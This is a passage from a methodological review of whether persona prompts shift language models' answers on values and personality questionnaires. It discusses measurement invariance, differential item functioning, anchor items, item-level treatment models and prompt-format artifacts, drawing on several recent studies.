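In a separate test without personas, all three models tended to agree with opposite statements, for example that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The researchers measured this as the difference between a model's scores on normal items and its flipped scores on reverse-keyed items. On a five-point scale, people average a difference of about 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. A trait score can hide this bias. Sühr and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a respondent who gives the same answer to every item ends up near the middle of the scale once the reverse-keyed items are flipped, and human averages are near the middle too.

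These results are limited by the use of models from 2023 and by the personas, which consisted of a few remarks about diet, work and hobbies. Such remarks may indicate a lot about a person's openness but too little about how much they worry for neuroticism to form a clear factor.

### Same structure, shifted intercepts

Comparing two sets of personas in the same model doesn't test whether either set answers like humans. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* made this kind of comparison in the invariance test used as an example in the previous section. GPT-4o-mini impersonated 153 men and 178 women, whose ages matched those of real British respondents, and rated their computer skills on 25 items. The two groups had the same factor pattern and nearly the same loadings, but different intercepts.

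An invented example shows why this matters for averages. Suppose the male personas' trait level is 0.2 higher than the female personas', and the scale has five items with loadings of 1. Each item should differ by 0.2. Now suppose the item about repairing a faulty device also has an intercept 1.0 higher for men, because the model has learned a stereotype about men and repairs. The average difference becomes 0.4, and half of it comes from that item's higher intercept. A second study that replaced the repair item with an unbiased one would find a difference of only 0.2.

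Three other scales in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* gave mixed results. On a questionnaire about noticing climate change, the CFI fell to .640 when the intercepts were held equal, but the factor model already fitted poorly before that (.827), so the later steps mean little. On two new scales, about shame over using AI and anxiety about AI, the simulated men and women passed every level of the test, and the CFI never dropped by more than .003. However, the researchers had built both scales by factor-analysing simulated answers and keeping the items that worked well in them, which may have made the test easier to pass.

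None of the four scales measures values, and the personas differed only in age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity. With so little information about each persona, a model's answers may vary along only one dimension. In the computer-skills study, each simulated person had a real counterpart of the same age and gender. All six simulated subscales correlated most strongly with the human problem-solving subscale (.29 to .35), even though only one of the six was meant to measure problem solving. The model probably based all its answers on a single estimate of how confident a person of that age and gender would be with computers.

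### Thirty-seven models and a panel of employees

The largest and most recent comparison with real people is *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026). It uses a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, with 68 items on attitudes to change at work, engagement and performance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and asked each model to answer as each person. The profiles had up to 11 details, such as age, education, sector and whether the person was a manager. The set of models dates from June 2026 and includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the models ran with minimal reasoning.

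A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the simulated answers resembled those of the whole panel. It combined the distribution of ratings, the correlations between items, reliability, group differences and the path from attitudes through engagement to performance. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored .81, compared with .89 for the real answers of the same 100 people.

They also tested a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates random answers with the right distribution for each item and the right correlations between items. It contains no language model and has no information about what the items mean. It scored .82 when fitted to the other 163 employees' answers, level with the best language model and above the other 36.

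This comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because only the copula had human answers to learn from, from 163 people. Matching it would be impressive for a researcher with no human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė respond that adding the profile details to the copula barely improved it, so those details contain little information about how the items relate. A model could also score well without simulating a person with traits. A simple classifier could tell any model's answers from human ones almost perfectly.

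To compare factor structures they used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which takes the loadings of the same items in two samples, a and b:

> φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

The coefficient φ equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. By convention, .85 to .94 counts as fair similarity. But φ can be high by accident. For example, if four items have loadings of .7, .6, .5 and .6 in people and .5, .6, .7 and .6 in a model, φ is .97 even though the strongest and weakest items have changed places, because all the loadings are positive and of similar size. So the researchers shuffled the item labels 500 times for each model and checked whether the real coefficient was higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

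| Scale | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 30 with a usable solution |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest average φ of any scale, but 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance on it. The evidence of real structure was much stronger for work performance, even though its average φ was slightly lower. Relying on the raw coefficients alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which scale the models reproduced best.

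The simulated answers also varied too little. A simulated employee's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.79 points across the items, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's, because the models avoided the ends of the scale. The simulated answers were too coherent as well. By a standard criterion, 33% of the pairs of subscales were too similar to count as separate in the human data, compared with 67% in the simulated data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model reduces a persona to one general direction, such as "hardworking", and applies it to every answer, but they haven't tested this.

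Yet the average shifts were often about right. Changing a persona from non-manager to manager, with everything else fixed, moved scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the persona's gender moved them by only 0.06, and the human data showed no reliable gender difference. A persona can therefore shift an average by a realistic amount even when the answers lack a human structure.

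Over-coherence in answers about values would not fit well as either a stable trait or an item artifact. If a persona makes all the answers more conscientious, or simply more favourable, the shift will appear across many items and may carry over to new ones, but it won't be specific to security or benevolence. Work questionnaires are perhaps more prone to this than the PVQ-RR, where a model has reason to rate some items low because some values oppose others.

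### Replacing the persona with a trained variable

If written descriptions set a model's traits poorly, one alternative is to set them with numbers. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) describes each simulated respondent by five numbers, one for each Big Five trait. A small trained network converts these numbers into eight artificial input vectors that replace the written persona, and other trained components inside the model adjust how it processes the item. The model's original weights stay fixed. Milano and Marocco trained the added parts on the answers of 15,775 people to 30 personality items, then tested them on 20 other items and on the BFI-2.

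The table shows average factor congruence with human data for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. The last row compares two random halves of the human sample.

| Condition | 20 new items | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No trait information | .28 | .23 |
| Persona prompt in words ("very high") | .46 | .61 |
| Persona prompt in numbers | .50 | .63 |
| Trained variable | .84 | .80 |
| Two halves of the human sample | .99 | .98 |

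The trained variable restored much, but not all, of the human structure. Over five training runs it averaged .85 on the new items, and Llama 3 8B reached .87. Neuroticism was the weakest factor in almost every comparison. A control without a language model received the same five numbers and a numerical summary of each item's text but scored only .40 and .28, so the structure depends on what the language model had already learned about what the items mean.

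The trained variable's advantage over persona prompts is less certain than it looks in the table. Milano and Marocco tested those prompts only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which probably role-plays poorly, and a larger one might do much better. Their method also favored the trained variable, because they calculated each person's five trait scores from all 50 items, including the 20 they later used for testing, and drew the simulated respondents' scores from the human distribution. The correlations between traits therefore come partly from the human data.

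Still, this is the one case in which we know that a latent variable causes the differences between respondents, because the researchers put it there. Yet congruence on new items was well below the human ceiling. So answers that only partly match the human structure are weak evidence that a persona has changed no latent variable. The model may have a real latent variable but turn it into answers differently than people do.

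The simulated respondents also answered questionnaires on other subjects. In all ten trained models, conscientiousness was the best predictor of grit and extraversion the best predictor of leadership, as in people, although the training data contained neither questionnaire. The expected trait was the best predictor of self-esteem in only five models and of procrastination in only six. The general favourable direction also remained. Openness has almost no correlation with grit in people (.08), but the correlation was .37 in the simulated respondents.

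## Does the persona move every item or only some?

Correlations and scale averages don't show whether a persona affects every item of a construct. Researchers can check this by testing each item for differential item functioning (DIF). For example, *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data* (Gilbert, Himmelsbach et al., 2024) cites evidence that crying easily does not indicate depression equally well in boys and girls, so a boy and a girl who are equally depressed may answer an item about crying differently.

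An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when soldier and nurse personas who care about security equally still answer it differently. If soldier personas care more about security than nurse personas do, they should agree more with every security item, so a difference in answers alone is not enough to show DIF.

### Matching the respondents

Suppose a researcher writes biographies of 100 nurses and 100 soldiers, and a model answers a set of security items as each of them. One item is about wanting a strong state, and the researcher counts a rating of 5 or 6 as agreement. Sixty-eight soldiers agree, but only 34 nurses. The researcher then sorts the biographies by their total score on the other security items:

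| Score on the other items | Nurses who agree | Soldiers who agree | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 50 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2.67 |
| Middle | 12 of 30 (40%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 2.67 |
| High | 12 of 20 (60%) | 44 of 55 (80%) | 2.67 |

The odds are the number who agree divided by the number who don't. In the low row they are 8/12 for soldiers and 10/40 for nurses, which gives an odds ratio of 2.67. If the soldiers in each row had agreed at the nurses' rate, 47 of them would have agreed, because more soldiers than nurses have high scores. So 13 points of the 34-point gap come from the soldiers' greater concern for security in general, and the other 21 are DIF.

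The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the rows into a single odds ratio:

> odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each row, A and B are the soldiers who agree and disagree, C and D are the nurses who agree and disagree, and N is everyone in the row. Here the odds ratio is again 2.67. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) describes the usual scale for judging its size, which comes from the Educational Testing Service, a US testing organization. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio multiplied by 2.35. Ignoring the sign, a score below 1 is negligible and a score of 1.5 or more is large. If half of one group agrees, a score of 1 means that about 39% of the matched respondents in the other group agree, and 1.5 means about 35%. The strong-state item scores 2.3.

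This example shows uniform DIF, since the odds ratio is the same at every level of the trait. In non-uniform DIF it varies. Soldiers with little concern for security might answer the item just as matched nurses do, while very security-minded soldiers agree far more often. The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss such patterns, especially if the effect changes direction along the scale. Logistic regression can detect them:

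> log-odds of agreeing = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

The score is the matching score, and the group is coded 0 for nurses and 1 for soldiers. If b₃ is zero, b₂ measures uniform DIF. A nonzero b₃ means the DIF is non-uniform.

Both methods depend on the matching score, so if several of the other items also have DIF, the researcher will match soldiers with the wrong nurses. The scores in the two conditions must also overlap. A prompt to put safety above everything else might move every questionnaire score near the top of the scale, while scores for the same biographies without the prompt stay in the middle. No row of the table would then contain both conditions, leaving nothing to compare.

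The main alternative is to estimate the trait with item response theory, which applies the idea of the factor model to choices between answers. In its common two-parameter form, the log-odds of agreeing equal an intercept plus the trait times the item's discrimination, which is the counterpart of a factor loading. The analyst fits the model twice, first holding the studied item's discrimination and intercept equal across the two groups, then letting both differ. If the second model fits much better, the item has DIF. The DIF is uniform if only the intercept differs, which is a failure of scalar invariance in a single item, and non-uniform if the discrimination differs.

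### Why the scale needs an anchor

As the earlier four-item example showed, the answers alone can't put both groups on one scale. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain why in *Differential Item Functioning*. If all of a group's trait levels rise by some amount, and each item's intercept in that group falls by that amount times the item's discrimination, every predicted answer stays the same. So if a persona adds an equal extra shift to a set of equally discriminating items, no amount of data can distinguish this from a change in the trait.

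Anchor items settle the matter by assumption. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items have no DIF and the other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. The second row shows what happens if the analyst wrongly chooses item 5 as the anchor:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Error in the trait difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
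| DIF with item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

Both rows predict the same answers. With the wrong anchor, the three sound items appear to have DIF and the worst item appears to have none. But the differences between items are the same in both rows. Item 5, for example, is 0.2 above item 4 in each, so a researcher can establish that a persona affects two items differently without knowing which one has DIF.

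One way to avoid choosing an anchor is to assume that most items are free of DIF. In *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used*, Halpin and Gilbert (2024) estimate the trait change separately from each item. They then find the value around which the most estimates cluster, giving little or no weight to items far from it. With enough respondents, this value approaches the true change as long as fewer than half of the items have DIF. In the four-item example, the artifact made item 1 imply a trait change of 3, while the other items implied 0. The average is 0.75, but the estimates cluster at 0. Halpin and Gilbert test whether the gap between the average and the cluster value is larger than chance would produce.

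Assuming that most items are sound is reasonable for a school test, where a few questions may be faulty, but it is riskier for personas. If the prompt mentions safety and four of the five security items do too, the shared word may raise all four scores by a similar amount. The method would then take those four as the largest cluster and treat the one item without the word as the outlier. Researchers would do better to choose anchors in advance from items that don't make it obvious what they measure, though these could also show differential item functioning (DIF).

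### Cancelling effects and trivial ones

Opposite item effects can also cancel in the average. A soldier persona might raise the rating for a strong state from 3 to 4.5, because soldiers serve the state, and lower the rating for avoiding danger from 3 to 1.5, because soldiers accept danger. The average would stay at 3. If a study reported only this average as the security score, the persona would appear to have no effect, even though both ratings changed by 1.5 points.

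An overall test of invariance would catch this, but it can also raise a false alarm. Halpin and Gilbert point out that DIF can be present without changing the conclusion. One slightly distorted item among twenty hardly affects the average, and distortions in opposite directions may cancel out.

False alarms could become routine with language models. Suppose 50% of matched questionnaires agree with an item in one condition and 48% in the other. With 100 independent questionnaires per condition, the standard error of this difference is about 7 points, so the difference is not statistically significant. With 100,000 per condition, the standard error is about 0.2 points and the difference is highly significant. Yet it measures 0.19 on the Educational Testing Service's scale, far below the limit for negligible DIF.

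The limits for calling DIF negligible or large are conventions, and they don't always agree. Cichrová and colleagues quote two published sets of limits for one logistic regression measure, the gain in explained variation when the model includes the group. A gain of 0.08 is negligible under the older set and large under the newer one. They also found in simulations that several common measures classify DIF inconsistently or understate it. Their own revised limits are for two-option items, so a study using the six-point Portrait Values Questionnaire would need to justify its own limits, perhaps by reporting how many rating points each item moves among matched respondents.

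### A persona prompt as an experimental treatment

Most DIF research compares groups that already exist, such as boys and girls. A persona prompt is something the researcher does to the model, which makes it more like a drug or a teaching method. Halpin and Gilbert adapt the factor model to this situation:

> shift in an item = loading × change in the trait + item-specific effect

They call the change in the trait "impact" and treat the item-specific effects as differential item functioning (DIF). By definition, only impact carries over to other items that measure the same trait.

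Education researchers have long had a similar problem. Halpin and Gilbert cite two reviews of teaching programmes, in which effects were 0.30 standard deviations larger in mathematics and 0.27 larger in science when the researchers had written the test. A test may contain questions from the programme's materials, much as a persona prompt may contain a phrase from the questionnaire. When Halpin and Gilbert reanalysed 34 datasets from 22 randomized trials, accounting for DIF substantially reduced the difference in effects between researchers' own tests and independent ones.

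Gilbert and colleagues list several reasons why a treatment may affect items unequally. If the treatment is teaching, it may cover only part of the test, or consist of tricks that work only on multiple-choice questions. A treatment may also change how people interpret an item, or make them better at identifying the answers the researcher wants. This last possibility is especially worrying with personas, because a prompt such as "answer as a person who puts safety above everything else" makes it fairly obvious which answers those are.

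A language model can answer under the same biography with and without the added persona sentence, and neither run affects the other. This makes the sentence's effect easier to isolate than a drug's effect in a clinical trial, where the same patient can't receive both the drug and the placebo at the same time. But the comparison only establishes that the sentence caused the shift, not that it acted through the trait.

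Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, state the missing assumption formally. The treatment must be unrelated to the errors in the items, so it can change the answers only by changing the trait. They show how to check this by estimating the relative loadings of two items in two ways, from the items' correlations with a third item and from the treatment's effects on them. If the model is correct, the two estimates agree. In the four-item example, the correlations would put the loading of item 2 at 0.8 times that of item 1. The persona whose trait rose shifted item 2 by 0.8 and item 1 by 1.0, which also gives a ratio of 0.8. The persona with the artifact shifted item 2 by 0 and item 1 by 3, which gives a ratio of 0. Like the other methods, this check would not detect an artifact proportional to the loadings.

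### The item-level treatment model

Testing items one at a time gives a list of suspects, but no overall measure of how unevenly a persona works. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, use a model that provides one. With a persona as the treatment, it looks like this for items with two possible answers:

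> log-odds of agreeing = trait + item easiness + ζ × persona
>
> trait = baseline + β × persona + individual variation

The persona variable is 1 with the prompt and 0 without it. The prompt's average effect on the trait is β. Each item also has its own deviation, ζ, so the total effect on an item is β + ζ. These deviations are uniform differential item functioning (DIF) caused by the prompt. They are assumed to follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so σ measures how much the prompt's effect varies across items.

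Suppose β is 0.8. If half of the questionnaires agree with an item without the persona, an effect of 0.8 raises agreement to 69%. About 95% of items lie within two standard deviations of the average:

| β | σ | Range of most item effects | Agreement, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 60% to 77% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 to 2.4 | 31% to 92% |

A persona with a σ of 0.2 raises nearly every item and will probably raise a new item of the same kind too. A persona with a σ of 0.8 lowers about one item in six. Both have the same average effect, so readers can't distinguish them if only the average is reported.

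The model also shows that collecting more answers to the same items can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few items. If a researcher has four security items and σ is 0.8, then even with perfect knowledge of how those four react, the average over all possible security items has a standard error of 0.8/√4 = 0.4. Collecting another million answers to each item wouldn't reduce this error, but writing 12 more items would halve it. This is a serious limitation for existing values questionnaires, which have only two to six items per value. Three items are hardly enough for a usable estimate of σ.

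The model needs no anchor item only because it assumes that the deviations average zero, so β includes any extra shift that all the items share. The model also gives every item the same loading. A pure change in the trait should move items with high loadings further, and the model would count that difference as unevenness. In the four-item example, the trait change shifted the items by 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, a standard deviation of about 0.17, while the artifact produced a standard deviation of about 1.3. A small σ is therefore compatible with a pure trait change, and a version of the model with unequal loadings is preferable when there are enough varied biographies to estimate the loadings.

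### What the antidepressants did

Gilbert and colleagues applied the model to 24 randomized trials that compared SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, with a placebo. They had Hamilton Depression Rating Scale ratings for 5,313 patients after six weeks of treatment. The scale's 17 items cover symptoms such as low mood, guilt, insomnia and weight loss. The drugs reduced the total score by 0.26 standard deviations.

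The item-level model gave an average effect of −0.20 on the log-odds scale. The standard deviation of the effects across symptoms (σ) was 0.18, almost as large as the average effect itself. For a new item about a similar symptom, the 95% prediction interval ran from −0.58 to 0.17, so the drugs might help a good deal or make the symptom slightly worse. Allowing for variation between symptoms nearly doubled the standard error of the average effect, from 0.027 to 0.052, which is equivalent to losing three quarters of the patients. Most of the increase is due to the small number of items, since variation across only 17 items contributes a standard error of 0.18/√17, or 0.044.

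The effect varied across items in a clear pattern. Six of the items form an older subscale designed to measure the severity of depression as a single dimension. When Gilbert and colleagues let the effect differ between these six and the other 11, it was −0.38 on the six and −0.11 on the rest. The variance of the item deviations (σ²) fell from 0.034 to 0.017, so subscale membership explained half of it. They also note that SSRIs can cause insomnia, stomach complaints, loss of appetite and sexual problems, all of which the full scale counts as symptoms of depression, so a drug can relieve depression while directly worsening scores on some of the items meant to measure it.

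The drug trials are a reason not to read too much into an uneven persona effect. The drugs' average benefit was real and statistically significant even though it was unevenly distributed, and a soldier persona might likewise have a real concern for security alongside a soldier's particular attitude to danger. But the trials also show how much the choice of items matters, since the same drugs would look more effective in a study that used only the six-item subscale.

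### Testing why some items move

The subscale analysis works for any feature of an item. The analyst adds the feature to the model, lets the persona's effect depend on it and checks how much σ² falls. For personas, three features seem most worth testing:

- Cue strength is how plainly the wording reveals the construct. Raters who don't know the results could score it for every item.
- Topic separates, for example, security items about the state from those about the home.
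- Format covers features such as reverse keying, or a choice between two options instead of a rating.

In an invented example, a persona has an average effect of 0.8 on 40 security items, with a σ of 0.8. Half of the items use words such as "safe" and "secure", and the other half describe situations without them. When the analyst adds cue strength to the model, the effect is 1.4 on the first half and 0.2 on the second. σ² falls from 0.64 to 0.28, so cue strength accounts for 56% of the unevenness. This would suggest that the persona mostly affects items in which the model can easily recognize the construct.

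There is some evidence that cues in the items affect models' answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that language models answered items for the same construct less consistently when the items contained fewer explicit cues. It also reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened value-specific answer patterns on the original 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire but not on versions with reduced cues.

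A larger shift on strongly cued items could also reflect a real change in the trait. The items with the most obvious topic may be the best measures of the trait, so a real change would move them furthest. To distinguish this from a cue effect, a researcher could estimate the loadings from varied biographies and check whether cue strength still predicts the shift among items with equal loadings. Another option is to write pairs of items that describe the same situation with and without the cue words. The analysis can't help if every item has a strong cue, because cue strength then doesn't vary.

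### What researchers have found with personas

No published study appears to test values items for DIF between persona conditions in the same model. The closest studies either test other kinds of items or ask a different question about them. Sühr and colleagues, for instance, discuss invariance between people and language models rather than between personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of a persona while keeping the rest fixed, which is the right experiment, but they calculated effects for subscales and not for single items. Changing a persona's education moved scores by 0.33 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.44, but this average doesn't show whether all the items moved or only one.

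*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a study for the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, comes closest to the missing test. Its researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude answer the CES-D, a widely used depression questionnaire, as people of different genders and other demographic groups. They then compared the items using an item response model for ordered ratings. They reported differential item functioning (DIF) between male and female personas, but its pattern differed from that in human data, so the models were not merely reproducing the known differences between men and women on this questionnaire. The researchers suspect that sampling variation explains the item differences better than wording does. If they are right, some of the DIF might disappear if the study were repeated. Their summary gives no effect sizes, and the CES-D measures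 symptoms, not values, so the result shows mainly that such a test is feasible.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject because it uses questions from the World Values Survey, but it doesn't test for DIF. It tested two open-weight models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, on 31 of the survey's questions, with and without the details of real American respondents, such as age, religion and income. Across more than 70,000 answers, the personas barely changed how often the models matched the real person's answer. Llama-2-13B went from 37.0% to 36.6% and Qwen3-4B from 39.1% to 39.8%, while random guessing would score 27.3%.

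Personas hardly changed the match rate on most questions, and a few questions accounted for the largest swings. On one of these, about confidence in the United Nations, personas made both models more accurate. The study shows that the benefit of personas depends on the question, but not whether personas change answers on only some questions, because a match rate can stay the same while the answers change. If a persona corrects 100 answers and makes 100 correct ones wrong, 200 answers have changed but the match rate has not. Testing whether the shifts are uneven would require comparing each model's answers with and without the persona and allowing for random variation, but Taday Morocho and colleagues collected only one answer per case.

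*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines how much of a real person's individuality a persona reproduces. It splits each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable. Of that, 55 percentage points were specific to the question and 6 came from a general tendency to answer high or low.

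Language models reproduced little of the question-specific variation between people. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 recovered an estimated 9% of it when given each participant's earlier survey records. Its predictions explained 0.1% of the variance in people's deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full records. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models did no better. Performance also differed greatly between topics. In the predictions released with the repeated survey, the model recovered question-specific differences worth 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about government policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions, although people differed about equally on both sets.

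These figures don't measure DIF, because the surveys cover many subjects. If a person cares a lot about security and little about adventure, Ahn and colleagues count the contrast as question-specific, even though two ordinary traits could explain it. Their results do suggest that a perfectly even shift would be a strange standard of realism, because real people have stable opinions on particular questions. Detailed personas mostly fail to reproduce those opinions.

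Personas' answers can also be too regular. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 1,300 Korean personas and asked each to rate its skill at 14 tasks on computers and mobile devices. The study evaluated the answers with a Rasch model, a form of item response theory in which all items discriminate equally, using item parameters from 6,245 real adults. On 12 of the 14 items, the personas' answers were less random than the model predicts. The personas also almost never chose the lowest rating, which people chose in 14% to 22% of their answers.

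Yet the same regular answers contained a large distortion specific to one item. When Song and Hong estimated item difficulty from the personas' answers alone, scanning for malware was 5.6 units harder than the average item on computers and 8.7 units harder on mobile devices. These gaps are three to four times the whole range of difficulties in the human data. People also found malware scanning the hardest task, so the model ranked it correctly but exaggerated its difficulty. The distortion did not show up in Cronbach's alpha, which was about .94.

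A DIF analysis can treat prompts as groups, even on a large scale. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation at the University of Washington, does so for five open-weight models and 6,005 ways of presenting test tasks. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and a small set of tasks became unusually easy or hard under particular prompts, apparently because the tasks were ambiguous. But the prompts differed in features such as the order of the answer options, and the tasks measured ability. Nobody seems to have used this approach for personas and values.

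Hyland and colleagues could start with the questionnaires that GPT-4o-mini has already filled in under their 21 personas, comparing each item's shift with the average shift of the three items for the same narrow value. Pooled over the 19 values, this would give 38 independent deviations per persona, enough for a rough estimate of σ. Their 300 repetitions per persona would allow a precise estimate of each item's shift but wouldn't give trustworthy loadings. The researchers would therefore need new questionnaires with varied biographies to find out whether the items that moved furthest were the best measures of the value or just the easiest to recognize.

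## How much of the shift comes from wording, order and answer format?

A persona may shift some items more than others partly because the items differ in content. A model's answers also depend on the form of the prompt, such as whether the answer options are labeled with numbers or letters. Schwager and colleagues measured how much form matters by varying it while keeping the prompt's meaning fixed.

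### 625 versions of one question

The five personas came from Nemotron, a dataset of invented Americans. One is a 28-year-old who enjoys DIY, yoga and street photography and puts off looking at her finances. Thirteen open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, played each persona. They answered two personality questionnaires in that role, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness.

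Four parts of the prompt came in five versions each:

- the persona description, with roughly the same facts in other words
- the task instruction, adapted from earlier studies
- the item, such as "Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say"
- the option symbols: 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5

Combining them gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for each pairing of persona and item. If a model responded only to meaning, it would give the same answer to all 625.

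Schwager and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to each of the five ratings, rather than a single answer. They compared prompts using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of probabilities into another, measured as the amount of probability moved times the number of scale points it moves. If one prompt gives 60% to a rating of 3 and 40% to a 4, and another gives 100% to a 4, then 60% has to move one point and the distance is 0.6. The measure also reflects changes that don't affect the average. A model that gives 50% each to 1 and 5 has the same average as one that always picks 3, but the distance between them is 2.

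On the BFI, answers to two prompts with the same persona and meaning differed by an average of 0.50 points in the most consistent model, Ministral 3B, and 1.05 points in the least consistent, Qwen3 0.6B. Larger models were generally more consistent in the Llama and Qwen families but not in the other two. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols shifted answers more than rewording the persona or the item did.

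To set these effects against the persona's, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in answers each component explains. A component explains a lot if answers vary much less among prompts that share the same version of it. They then summarized the result for each item:

> artifact share = A / (A + P)

A is the sum of the shares of variation explained by the four components of form, and P is the share explained by the choice of persona. For example, if the choice of persona explains 20% of the variation, the instruction 14%, the symbols 11%, the item wording 3% and the persona wording 2%, then A is 30% and the artifact share is 30/50, or 60%. The formula leaves out the other half of the variation, which comes from combinations of components.

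The artifact share exceeded 50% for many BFI items. The persona's influence grew with model size, but some items still had an artifact share above 50% at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item's artifact share was between 80% and 100% in most of the models.

The 50% threshold needs careful interpretation because it compares four components combined with one. If all five mattered equally, the artifact share would be 80%. In the example above it is 60%, even though the persona is the largest single influence. The share also depends on which personas a study compares. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that five ordinary people with hobbies may differ little in narcissism. The persona would probably have explained more of the variation if they had compared a soldier and a nun.

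Some of the versions treated as equivalent also differ in meaning. One rewording of the 28-year-old turns her habit of putting off financial reviews into financial struggles and heavy economic pressure, which ought to make her more anxious. One instruction tells the model to match its description, while another only announces a psychological evaluation. The persona rewording matters less because persona wording had some of the smallest effects. Differences in meaning can't explain the effect of the option symbols, which have no bearing on anyone's personality.

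The results may not hold for larger models or for other ways of collecting answers. Schwager and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the probabilities at the position where the answer should begin, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely. Most of the models put 10% to 15% of their probability on something other than the answer options, and the two larger Ministral models put over 30% there. But failure to follow the format can't fully explain the instability, because Qwen3 8B and 14B put nearly all their probability on valid options and were still about as unstable as models of similar size.

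### Does the format change the shift?

A format effect that is the same with and without the persona cancels out of the value shift. In this invented example, replacing numbers with letters raises a model's answer by 0.8 points when it has no persona:

| Option symbols | No persona | Persona | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| A–E, same effect in both conditions | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
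| A–E, no effect under the persona | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the letters change every answer but leave the shift intact, while in the third they remove most of it. The artifact share counts the letters' average effect in both cases, so a share above 50% doesn't mean that more than half of a persona's shift is an artifact. The formula leaves out combinations of factors, so it doesn't measure whether the persona's effect depends on the format, which is what matters for the shift.

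Schwager and colleagues report that these combinations account for large parts of the variation. Some of that variation may come from instructions interacting with symbols, which has nothing to do with the persona. Someone could settle this with their data by subtracting one persona's answer from another's in each of the 625 versions and measuring how much the difference varies. Until then, it is safest to assume that a shift measured with a single prompt format in a small open model could be much larger or smaller in another format.

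### Reordering and rewording in larger models

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (PERSIST), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters. They gave each model two questionnaires, shuffling the questions into 250 random orders, and usually set the temperature to 0 so that sampling randomness wouldn't add to the differences. Each model could see its earlier answers. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even above 400 billion parameters the standard deviation of the answers to a question was more than 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

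Errors of this size are tolerable in a long questionnaire but a problem in a short one. If the errors are independent, the average of nine items has a standard deviation of 0.1, while a Schwartz value measured with two items has one of 0.21. For that two-item value, the difference between two conditions, each measured once in its own random order, has a standard deviation of 0.30. Researchers could easily mistake a difference of that size for a small persona effect. Repeating the questionnaire in many orders and averaging the results solves this particular problem with little extra work.

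Personas still had clear effects after such averaging. Tosato and colleagues compared a standard assistant with a Buddhist monk, a teacher and two clinical profiles (antisocial personality and schizophrenia). Averaged across models, the clinical profiles raised scores on undesirable traits and lowered them on desirable ones, while the monk and the teacher scored lower than the assistant on undesirable traits. So the direction of these shifts doesn't depend on one particular order of questions.

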